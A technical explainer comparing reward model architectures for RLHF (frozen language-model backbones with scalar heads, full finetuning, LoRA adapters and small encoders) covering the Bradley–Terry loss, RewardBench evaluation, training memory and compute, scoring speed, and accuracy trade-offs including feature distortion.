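# Reward model architectures compared: scalar heads on frozen language models, full finetuning, low-rank adapters and small encoders

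## What is a reward model, and which parts of it can be trained?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which represents how good the response is. Developers of language models use one when they cannot define quality with a rule. For example, no short program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, but most people can say which of two letters they would rather receive, and a network can learn to predict such choices from many recorded examples. Training a language model against a reward learned this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, attribute RLHF's popularity largely to the fact that nobody has to specify the reward explicitly.

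In RLHF, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the classic algorithm, but the arithmetic is easier to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). As *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Responses that scored above the mean become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, such as a game that returns points, except that the developer has to train the reward model.

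A reward model is also useful when the policy does not change. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, classify this as a way to use more computation at inference time. They also describe rejection sampling, in which developers sample many responses, rank them by reward and keep the best for further training.

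Generative reward models write verdicts and rationales as text instead of returning only a score (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026). Score-only models "remain the standard reward interface in RLHF pipelines", according to *Open Rubric System* (2026), and a preliminary experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests one reason. They compared a generative model with a score-only model, using the same 3-billion-parameter backbone and the same preference data for both. The generative model ranked responses much better, but it lost most of its lead when reinforcement learning required a number for each response.

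### From text to score

A reward model might score the response "Air scatters blue light more than red." to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" A tokeniser joins the two and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. The last layer outputs one vector per token, called the final hidden state and usually written h.

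A chat model would now multiply the last hidden state by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and pick the next token from those scores. A reward model has a much smaller layer in that place, the scalar head:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here w is a vector with as many entries as h, and b is a single number, so the head of this Llama model would contain 4,097 trainable numbers, in addition to the eight billion in the backbone, the transformer that produces h. The head multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, adds the products and then adds b. Two responses with the same h get the same score whatever w is, so the reward model can only detect differences in quality that are already present in the hidden state.

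The transformer produces one hidden state per token, but the head takes only one vector as input. Which hidden state to use depends on the kind of transformer. Most language models that generate text are decoders, in which each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The hidden state at "sky", for example, depends only on "Why is the sky". The head is therefore applied to the last token's hidden state, the only one that draws on the whole text. Lambert's sample code uses the last real token, by default an end-of-sequence marker, and skips the padding, which is filler tokens added to make all texts in a batch the same length.

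In an encoder, such as BERT or its successor DeBERTa, each token attends to the tokens on both sides, so every position can draw on the whole text. The reward head usually reads the hidden state of a special classification token at the start, though averaging the hidden states of all tokens is also common. Averaging is possible in a decoder too, but the mean would include the prompt tokens' states, which contain no information about the response. Encoders and decoders behave much alike for the user. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) places encoder classifiers and reward models in one broad class because both go from input to decision in one or a few forward passes, without generating text token by token.

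### The Bradley–Terry loss

A new head starts with random weights and its scores mean nothing. The usual training data consists of trios: a prompt, the response an annotator chose and the response the annotator rejected. To turn a choice into something a network can learn from, nearly everyone uses a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, always positive, and assumes that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

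$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

which is the sigmoid function, σ, applied to the difference between the two scores. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other response, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training follows the slope of the loss. With respect to the score difference, the slope is −(1 − 0.69) = −0.31 for the correctly ordered pair and −0.69 for the wrongly ordered one, so the wrongly ordered pair has more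 than twice as much effect on the weights. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The model scores the two responses in separate passes, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so b cancels and the loss never changes it. Both responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, so the model could add any amount that depends only on the prompt without changing the loss. A score of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.4 on another therefore do not establish which response is better. This doesn't affect best-of-N sampling or GRPO, which compare responses to a single prompt, but it does affect a data filter that applies one cut-off to all prompts. Scores from different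 reward models are even less comparable, and Malik and colleagues converted them to ranks before comparing models.

The statistical assumption is also a simplification, as most of its users know. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that the formula does not imply that human values are a single number, and calls the fitted reward a proxy. *Open Rubric System* reasonably objects that a scalar compresses quite different preferences into one figure. If half the annotators want brevity and half want detail, the best-fitting difference in reward between a short answer and a long one is zero, the same as it should be for two answers that nobody can tell apart.

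Developers can also train the scalar head with binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification, when each response is labelled correct or incorrect individually rather than compared with another. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists both this loss and Bradley–Terry as usual practice for models with a scalar head.

### Four designs, and the weights each one trains

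The gradient of the loss reaches the head first and can then pass back through every layer of the backbone. The developer decides how far back it goes.

The most restrictive design freezes the backbone, so its weights keep their pretrained values and only w and b change. The hidden state of a given text therefore stays fixed. The score difference is w · (h_chosen − h_rejected), and training becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two fixed vectors. With a linear head this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. The drawback is that the backbone learned its hidden states for predicting the next token, and a linear head can use only the information they contain in linearly readable form. Some developers add a hidden layer to the head to extract a little more.

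Full finetuning trains every weight in the backbone. Lambert and colleagues describe reward models in RLHF as being made this way, by copying the language model and training the copy on preference data. Training can reshape the hidden states so that a linear head can separate good responses from bad ones. But Pan and colleagues warn that the mismatch between the backbone's original objective and the new task can distort good pretrained representations, making the model less reliable on text unlike its training data. This risk, along with cost, is the main argument for training fewer weights.

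Low-rank adapters are the compromise. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced them, leaves each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds a trainable correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Here r is the rank of the correction, not the reward. Because r is far smaller than d or k, B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W. When d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, they hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. B starts at zero and A at random values, so BA is initially zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The scalar head has no pretrained version to correct, so developers train it in full alongside the adapters.

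The method rests on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", even though the weight matrices themselves do not. An adapter rank of zero leaves the backbone frozen. *LoRA* argues that adapters on all weight matrices roughly recover the expressiveness of full finetuning when their rank is as high as that of the matrices themselves. Only experiments can show whether a low adapter rank is enough to learn human preferences.

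The fourth design uses a small encoder as its backbone, such as DeBERTa or the more recent ModernBERT, typically with a few hundred million parameters. The developer puts a scalar head on the encoder's classification token and trains all the weights, as in full finetuning. The encoder is much smaller than the decoders used in the other designs, and it learned to restore or detect altered words in a text rather than to continue the text. It runs as a separate program beside the language model whose responses it scores.

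### Pairwise accuracy and the two RewardBenches

Reward models are usually compared by pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. A pair counts as correct whether the preferred and rejected responses score 1.2 and 0.4 or 0.41 and 0.40, because the measure uses only the order of the scores. GRPO, for example, also uses the distances between them. Random scoring gets 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is less certain because annotators disagree with one another. Lambert and colleagues cite a ceiling of 60 to 70% on some older preference test sets, so an accuracy of 68% can be close to the best possible on one test set and poor on another.

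Their benchmark, RewardBench, avoids much of this by choosing pairs whose labels have a reason someone can check. A typical pair contains working code and the same code with a bug. The pairs fall into five sections. Chat contains fairly easy comparisons, and Chat Hard includes responses that look good but answer a subtly different question. Safety tests whether the reward model scores refusals above harmful answers, and helpful answers above refusals when a harmless question merely contains an alarming word. Reasoning covers mathematics and code. The fifth section, Prior Sets, collects the older preference data and counts half as much as each of the others in the final average because it is noisy. The reward model scores the two responses in each pair independently, and random guessing would get 50% in every section.

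Most items in RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, have one correct response and three incorrect ones. The model gets credit only if the correct response scores highest, so chance accuracy falls to 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, chosen to reduce the risk that reward models were trained on them. The benchmark covers six domains: factuality, precise instruction following (for instance "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. The ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and has its own metric. The metric checks that every right answer outscores every wrong one, and that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Ties is the only domain in either version of RewardBench where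 the size of a score difference matters. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains.

Scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, led the first in 2024 with 89.0 and scores 66.5 on the second. Part of that drop comes from harder questions and part from the four-response format, in which the correct response must beat three others. A model that wins 90% of its pairs would get about 73% of four-response items right if the three comparisons were independent (0.9 cubed). They are not quite independent because they share the same correct response, so the format alone usually lowers the score by less than that.

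Small gaps on single domains may also be noise. Precise instruction following has only 160 prompts, so at 40% accuracy, near where many strong models score, the standard error is almost four percentage points.

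## What does each design cost to train, store and run?

A reward model's dimensions determine most of the compute and storage it needs, though nobody can predict its benchmark score from them. Suppose a developer builds the frozen, low-rank and fully finetuned designs on Llama 3.1 8B, and trains an encoder with 400 million parameters, about the size of ModernBERT-large. The training set contains 100,000 preference pairs, and each response is 500 tokens long, including its prompt. One pass over the data therefore covers 200,000 texts, or 100 million tokens.

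### The number of trained weights

Each of Llama's 32 layers has seven weight matrices, four in attention and three in the feed-forward network. A backbone matrix with d rows and k columns has dk weights, and an adapter of rank r on that matrix adds r(d + k).

| Matrices in one layer | Shape | Weights in each | Rank-16 adapter on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and output (2) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 131,072 |
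| Key and value (2) | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million | 81,920 |
| Feed-forward (3) | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million | 294,912 |

Each layer has 218 million weights, and its adapters add 1.31 million. Across 32 layers, that makes 6.98 billion weights and 41.9 million adapter weights. The token lookup table has another 0.53 billion weights, so the backbone has 7.5 billion parameters without the adapters. The "8B" in the model's name also includes the vocabulary output matrix, which the scalar head replaces.

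Full finetuning trains all 7.5 billion weights of the Llama backbone. Rank-16 LoRA trains about 42 million, or 0.56% as many. The encoder is a nineteenth of the backbone's size, but all 400 million of its weights are trained, nearly ten times as many as with LoRA. With a frozen backbone, only the 4,096 entries of w change, since b cancels.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives 0.70 billion LoRA parameters for the same model at rank 256, slightly more than the 0.67 billion calculated from the shapes above. An adapter on the vocabulary output matrix, which a reward model doesn't have, would account for the difference.

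### Sixteen bytes per trained weight

A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the backbone alone needs 15 GB. Training needs much more, because Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, adds up the bytes for mixed-precision training, in which the network computes with 16-bit numbers and the optimiser works in 32 bits:

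$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{weight}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{gradient}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{32-bit copy}} + \underbrace{4 + 4}_{\text{two averages}} = 16 \text{ bytes}$$

The optimiser needs the 32-bit copy of the weight because single updates are tiny. Just above 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so an update of 0.0001 would be lost in rounding, even if training repeated it many times. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same 16 bytes. Some optimisers keep coarser averages and need less memory, though *ZeRO* warns that this may weaken the guarantee that training converges.

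Full finetuning takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 7.5 billion weights needs 120 GB. That is more than one 80 GB data-centre GPU can hold, so full finetuning of an 8B reward model normally takes several GPUs. The method in *ZeRO* splits the weights, gradients and optimiser state between them. With four GPUs, each holds 30 GB, and they exchange 1.5 times as much data as in ordinary parallel training.

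A frozen weight has no gradient or optimiser state, so it takes up only two bytes of memory. LoRA therefore needs about 16 GB, of which 15 GB is for the backbone and 0.67 GB for the adapters. The scalar head adds 64 KB in any design that uses it. The encoder needs 6.4 GB. Full finetuning needs nearly eight times as much memory as LoRA, because almost every weight takes up 16 bytes instead of two. The ratio is about the same in larger models. For Llama 3.1 70B, *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,120 GB for full finetuning and 142 GB for rank-16 LoRA.

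### Why LoRA still needs memory for activations

These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps from the forward pass so that it can compute gradients afterwards. Suppose a linear layer computes y = Wx, and let a bar mark the gradient of the loss with respect to a quantity. The backward pass computes

$$\bar{x} = W^\top \bar{y} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{W} = \bar{y}\,x^\top$$

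The first product passes the gradient to the layer below and needs only W. The second gives the change to W and needs the layer's input x from the forward pass. If W is frozen, training skips the second product, so the linear layer need not keep its input, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out.

Standard LoRA loses this saving because the gradient of the adapter matrix A, $B^\top \bar{y}\,x^\top$, contains the same x. The nonlinear steps between the linear layers, such as normalisation and the softmax in attention, also need stored values, because the gradient passes through these steps to reach the adapters further down. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression*, measured memory use on Llama 2 7B. With LoRA, gradients and optimiser state took less than 1 GB, while activations reached 64 GB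 at the longest texts and largest batches. The figures for the largest settings are estimates, since those settings did not fit on the consumer GPU used for the tests.

*ZeRO* estimates that a GPT-2-style model stores about 12 numbers per token for each layer and each entry of the hidden state. With the example's 32 layers and hidden size of 4,096, that makes 1.6 million numbers, or 3.1 MB, per token. The true figure is probably higher because Llama's feed-forward network is wider than GPT-2's. Both responses in a pair enter the loss together, so one pair takes 3.1 GB and a batch of 16 pairs takes 50 GB. Adding 50 GB to both designs brings LoRA to 66 GB and full finetuning to 170 GB, which reduces the gap from eightfold to a factor of 2.6.

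The same rule gives 11 GB of activations for the encoder, assuming ModernBERT-large's 28 layers and hidden size of 1,024. Together with 6.4 GB of weights and optimiser state, this would still fit on a 24 GB consumer card. *FedQuad* (2025) reports that activations also took up most of the memory during LoRA training of RoBERTa-large, an encoder of similar size.

The standard way to reduce activation memory is checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. According to *ZeRO*, this reduces activation memory for a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 60 GB to about 8 GB, for 33% more computation. For LoRA the increase is about 50%, because the extra forward pass takes as much computation as in full finetuning while the rest of the training step takes less. Other methods compress the activations. LoRA-FA freezes the adapter's A matrix at its random starting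 values, so training needs to store only Ax, which has 16 numbers per token at rank 16, instead of x, which has 4,096. *CARE-LoRA* (2026) argues that a fixed A restricts what the adapter can learn and lowers its performance. Shi and colleagues instead store a low-rank approximation of each activation, and report about 80% less activation memory than LoRA at competitive accuracy.

A developer can also put adapters only in the upper layers. The gradient then stops at the lowest adapter, so training doesn't need to store activations for the layers below it. A frozen backbone with a scalar head is the extreme case, since the gradient stops at the head and the only activation training needs is h.

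### Training compute

Passing one token through a network of N weights takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. In full finetuning, the backward pass takes another 4N, half for the gradients of each layer's input and half for the gradients of its weights, so training takes 6N in total. LoRA skips the weight gradients of the frozen matrices, which leaves 4N plus the work on the adapters. For a square matrix with side 4,096 and adapters of rank 16, Thinking Machines' exact formula puts the adapter work at an extra 1.2% on top of the 4N. A frozen backbone needs only the 2N forward pass, and the developer can run it just once by saving the hidden states.

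The table applies these counts to the 100 million tokens in the example. The times are for a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak. The last column is for ten training runs on the same data, for example to compare learning rates.

| Design | Operations per token | One pass over the data | GPU time | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 6N | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |
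| LoRA, rank 16 | about 4N | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 hours | 21 hours |
| Frozen backbone, saved states | 2N, once | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 hour | 1.0 hour |
| Encoder (N = 0.4 billion) | 6N | 0.24 × 10¹⁸ | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours |

These figures are rough. Counting the lookup table in N overstates the Llama figures by about 7%, because looking up a token's vector takes no multiplication. The 2N estimate also leaves out the work of comparing tokens in attention, which adds less than 2% at 500 tokens. Neither correction changes the order. The encoder needs by far the least compute for a single run, but the frozen backbone needs less from the seventh run onward.

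LoRA's saving of a third is the least reliable figure in the table, because adapters slow a GPU down by more than their arithmetic suggests. Zhu and colleagues timed a 4,096 × 4,096 layer with and without an adapter. The adapter cut throughput by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass, and the slowdown was almost the same at rank 16 and rank 32. The adapter's thin matrices require very little arithmetic for each number the GPU reads, so the processor mostly waits for memory. The dropout, scaling and addition around the adapter also each read and write the full activations again. With the adapter, the layer moved up to 2.64 times as much data.

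If each of the three large multiplications in full finetuning takes one unit of time, the LoRA layer at these speeds takes 1.67 units forward and 1.56 backward. The total of 3.2 units is slightly more than the 3 units for full finetuning. Zhu and colleagues wrote software that merges the small operations and runs the layer 1.27 times as fast on average, which would reduce the total to about 2.5 units. Complete training runs also include attention, optimiser steps and traffic between GPUs, so the real saving has to be measured.

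### Saving the hidden states

A frozen backbone's hidden states never change, so it has to run only once over the training set. The developer saves the last token's state for each response and trains the head on the saved states. Each state has 4,096 two-byte entries, about 8 KB, so 200,000 responses take up 1.6 GB. A linear head needs only the difference between the two states in each pair, which halves the file. A laptop is enough to train the head, because one pass over all 200,000 states takes about five billion operations, a third of what the backbone needs to process a single token.

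The file is this small because the head reads one token at one layer. Testing which of the 32 layers works best requires saving 52 GB, and a head that pools over all tokens needs the final state of each, which takes 820 GB. Any change to the backbone or to the format of the prompt and response makes the file unusable. Saved states reduce the compute needed for training, but not for scoring during reinforcement learning, because every new response needs its own pass through the backbone.

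Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained heads this way in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their backbone was FsfairX, an existing reward model based on Llama 3 8B, with its scalar head removed. Computing the hidden states for 256 texts took 9.4 seconds, and storing them took 4.4 MB, or 17 KB per text, about what 4,096 numbers need in 32-bit precision. Their head is a 12-million-parameter diffusion network, far larger than a linear layer, that turns random noise into a reward over several steps. Training it on 569,000 examples still took only 1.1 GPU-hours on an Nvidia A800. Computing the hidden states for those examples would take another 5.8 hours at the measured speed, one text at a time.

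### The finished model: storage and scoring

After training, the developer can add the product BA to W and discard the adapter. The sum has the same shape as W, so a merged LoRA model does exactly the same multiplications as the original. The same is true of a fully finetuned model, which has new values in the same matrices, and of a frozen backbone that runs separately from the policy. Each uses 2N operations per token, or 7.5 trillion for a 500-token response, and 15 GB of memory. The head adds about 8,000 operations. The encoder needs 0.4 trillion operations for the same response, about one nineteenth as many, and 0.8 GB. These figures are for pointwise scoring, and a pairwise model needs extra passes to compare responses with one another.

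A frozen backbone takes fewer resources to run only when it shares its weights with a model already in memory, either the policy or another reward model. Each additional fully finetuned reward model takes up 15 GB on disk, an encoder 0.8 GB, a set of unmerged adapters 84 MB and a linear head 8 KB. Ten fully finetuned models thus need 150 GB, while ten sets of adapters and one backbone need less than 16 GB. Thinking Machines note that common inference servers can keep many adapters in memory and apply them to different requests in the same batch. However, this requires keeping the adapters separate and running their small multiplications every time.

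### Measured scoring speeds

In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) timed two encoder reward models on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 3060 GPU (6 GB of memory) and an AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor. The main model uses DeBERTa-v3-large (about 435 million parameters), and the other uses Electra-large (about 335 million). All tests ran in 32-bit precision on 60 conversations from a public preference dataset, with an average length of 221 tokens per conversation. The table gives the median time DeBERTa took to score one response at batch size 1.

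| Software | GPU | Processor only |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, default mode | 57 ms | 602 ms |
| PyTorch behind a web service (FastAPI) | 63 ms | 582 ms |
| PyTorch, compiled | 19 ms | 629 ms |
| ONNX Runtime, called from C++ | 27 ms | 336 ms |

Compiling the model in PyTorch, which merges its operations into fewer, larger ones in advance, makes it run three times as fast on the GPU. On the CPU, compiling doesn't help, and ONNX Runtime, a separate program for running trained networks, is the fastest option. Calling ONNX Runtime from Python took 349 ms, practically the same as from C++. Compiled PyTorch has to recompile for each new text length, and because the test used a fixed set of 60 texts, it didn't measure how often that would happen in reinforcement learning.

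Batching had a larger effect. With ONNX Runtime on the GPU, DeBERTa scored 39.8 responses per second at batch size 1. When Pulipaka and colleagues grouped responses of similar length, throughput rose to 51.5 at batch size 2 and 53.7 at batch size 8. When they padded responses without grouping them, it fell to 11.1 and 10.0 at those batch sizes. They describe this padding once as extending every text to a fixed length and once as extending it to the longest text in the batch. Only the first description fits the drop at batch size 2, because padding two texts to the length of the longer one can at most double the work. On the CPU, grouped batches were never faster than batch size 1, which ran at 3.1 responses per second.

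The findings on batching also held for Electra. In default PyTorch on the processor, Electra first appeared to take more than twice as long as DeBERTa, but DeBERTa was slower in a later run. Pulipaka and colleagues report the contradiction and advise against relying on those figures. They also tested on only one laptop and included no 8B model.

For a model of that size, Wang and colleagues timed FsfairX with its scalar head, 7.5 billion parameters in all, on 256 texts from RewardBench 2. At batch size 1 on A800 GPUs, it took 39 ms per response and 14.1 GB of memory. This time can't be compared directly with DeBERTa's 19 ms, because the A800's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic is nearly thirty times that of the laptop GPU in 32-bit arithmetic, and the texts were different. The diffusion head, timed on the same hardware and texts as the scalar head, contains 0.16% of the parameters but raised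 the total time to 64 ms, because its ten denoising steps have to run one after another.

### How much scoring speed matters in reinforcement learning

Roitman's example of a very large GRPO run has 100,000 batches of 512 prompts with eight responses each, or about 400 million calls to the reward model. At 39 ms per call, that takes 185 days on one GPU. Roitman estimates that replacing a 7B reward model with a 350-million-parameter encoder could double the scoring speed and save days of GPU time on a large cluster. This is a cautious estimate, since the 7B model has twenty times as many parameters. Roitman also says that production systems store reward model weights in 8 bits for scoring, which would cut the Llama model from 15 GB to 7.5 GB.

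Many runs are far smaller. The PPO experiment in *Diffusion Reward Models* had 131 updates with 480 responses each, or 62,880 reward model calls. At the same 39 ms per call, FsfairX would score them all in 41 minutes. In a run of that size, choosing an encoder over an 8B model makes almost no difference to the total time.

Scoring also takes a small share of each training step. Pulipaka and colleagues cite measurements in which generating the responses took over 85% of the step and updating the policy roughly 10%, which leaves about 5% at most for scoring and everything else. Generation is slow because the policy generates one token at a time and the GPU has to reread all the policy's weights for each one, while a reward model processes a finished response in a single pass. Those measurements come from one system, and scoring would take a larger share with long prompts and short answers.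 Where generation takes most of the time, the encoder's main benefit is that it leaves 14 GB of GPU memory free for generating more responses at once.

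## How much accuracy is lost by freezing the language model?

Repeated training runs take almost no compute when the backbone is frozen, but the head must use hidden states that the backbone learned for another purpose. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) measured how much this reduces accuracy in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small chat model from Google, on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. They froze the backbone in one version, tuned it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss in another, and tuned it with an extra loss that protects the hidden states in a third.

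The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent on 8,000 held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two test sets from other sources. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench consists of human judgements of chatbot answers.

| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
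| 8,000 | Tuned with extra loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Tuned with extra loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Tuned with extra loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

On Unified-Feedback, increasing the training data from 8,000 pairs to 400,000 improves the frozen model's accuracy by 1.6 points and the tuned model's by 6.0, so the accuracy lost by freezing grows from 3.9 points to 8.3. Accuracy measured on 8,000 pairs has a standard error of about half a point, so these gaps are not noise. The frozen model's margin over the 50% expected from guessing is 76% of the tuned model's margin with 8,000 training pairs and 62% with 400,000.

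The frozen model's accuracy levels off early, as expected if the hidden states limit it. More pairs can improve the estimate of w, but they can't add information to h. Too little training is probably not the reason. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, which is small for a head that starts from random weights, but the run on 400,000 pairs made ten times as many updates as the run on 40,000 and its accuracy was 0.1 points lower.

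The results on other sources are less clear. With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen model beats the tuned one by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that tuning damaged the backbone's features. However, HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparisons, so the difference is about eight comparisons, and each score has a standard error of around three points. The two models are level on MT-Bench. A safer conclusion is that the tuned model's advantage on Unified-Feedback did not carry over to either outside test. With 400,000 pairs it did, and the tuned model leads by 7.0 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.7 on MT-Bench.

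### The tuned model used LoRA

According to the appendix, the tuned models in these experiments were trained with rank-32 LoRA adapters for two passes over the data. Yang and colleagues give no separate settings for the 8,000-pair run, which presumably used the same ones. The table therefore compares a frozen backbone with low-rank adapters, and full finetuning might have done better or worse than the "tuned" rows.

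It is unclear whether the frozen model's head was linear, because the main text calls it nonlinear but the appendix gives every baseline a linear head. If it was linear, the frozen rows show how much information about preferences a linear layer can read from Gemma's last hidden state. The nonlinear head that Yang and colleagues use elsewhere has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, or about 2.1 million weights on Gemma 2B. If the frozen model had that head, the result would be stronger evidence against freezing, because even a flexible head with 400,000 examples could not extract more from the hidden states.

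### Feature distortion

The damage that Yang and colleagues suspect is called feature distortion. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues described it in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). It starts with the gradients that the head sends into the backbone. For the Bradley–Terry loss they are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\text{chosen}}} = -(1-p)\,w \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\text{rejected}}} = (1-p)\,w$$

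where p is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. Each training step pushes the chosen response's hidden state along w and the rejected response's hidden state the opposite way. At the start w is random, so this direction has nothing to do with quality. The pushes are also strong, since p is still near 0.5. The backbone changes its features to suit an arbitrary head before the head has learned to use the features.

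These changes mostly affect text that resembles the training data. A weight matrix's gradient has the layer's input as a factor, so a step of gradient descent doesn't change the layer's output for inputs orthogonal to the training inputs. The features for those inputs stay the same, but the head has adapted to the changed features of the training data.

Suppose a backbone has a single feature, which is 1 higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one in both English and French. Separate weights compute the feature in each language. Annotators pick the correct answer 73% of the time, so the best-fitting score difference is 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. All the training pairs are in English. With a frozen backbone, training moves the head's only weight, w, to 1, so the score difference is also 1 in French.

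Suppose training can also change the English feature gap, a, which starts at 1, and w starts at an unlucky −1.5. The English score difference is aw. Its slope is w with respect to a and a with respect to w, so gradient descent in very small steps keeps a² − w² constant, in this case at −1.25. This means w can't reach zero, so it stays negative. Training ends at a = −0.74 and w = −1.34, whose product is 1, so the model fits the English data as well as the frozen one does. The French feature gap is still 1, so the French score difference is −1.34 and the model prefers wrong answers. Starting from a less extreme w = −0.5 does less harm, with a final French score difference of 0.83.

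Training the head first avoids the problem. In the example, w reaches 1 while a is still 1, so tuning has nothing left to correct. In a real model, tuning would still alter the features, but along a direction that already separates good responses from bad ones. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten image-classification datasets. On average, full finetuning was 2 percentage points more accurate than a frozen backbone in-distribution and 7 points less accurate out-of-distribution. Training the head before the whole network beat ordinary full finetuning by 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution.

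LoRA doesn't prevent feature distortion by itself, because the first gradient that reaches B already contains the random w.

Another possible cause of the HHH-Alignment result is that the tuned model learned patterns in the training set that don't hold elsewhere, such as a preference for longer answers. Training the head first would not prevent this. Testing a model with a pretrained head would have helped to tell the two explanations apart, but Yang and colleagues did not include one.

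### Keeping the backbone able to generate text

Their own remedy keeps the random head and gives the backbone a second task. The generalizable reward model (GRM), which is the "tuned with extra loss" model in the table, retains the vocabulary output layer alongside the scalar head. Both read the same hidden states, and the output layer has to go on predicting the text of the chosen response. The loss for a pair is

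$$\mathcal{L} = 0.99\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} - 0.01 \log \sigma\big(0.1 \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\big)$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to the whole chosen response y after the prompt x. For a response of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, log π is −200, and the second term is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. When z is strongly negative, −log σ(z) is almost exactly −z. The term is therefore nearly the same as the ordinary next-token loss, summed over the response, with a weight of 0.001. Yang and colleagues also tried the ordinary loss with that weight. With 400,000 pairs it gave 73.3, 80.2 and 73.6% on the three test sets, all within half a point of GRM.

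GRM's loss comes from a game in which a policy tries to exploit the reward model during training. The optimal policy in this game has an exact formula in terms of the reward, and substituting it turns the game into the Bradley–Terry loss plus two text-generation losses. GRM then replaces the optimal policy with the output layer. Training does not force the output layer to match the formula, so the derivation motivates the loss but does not guarantee that it works.

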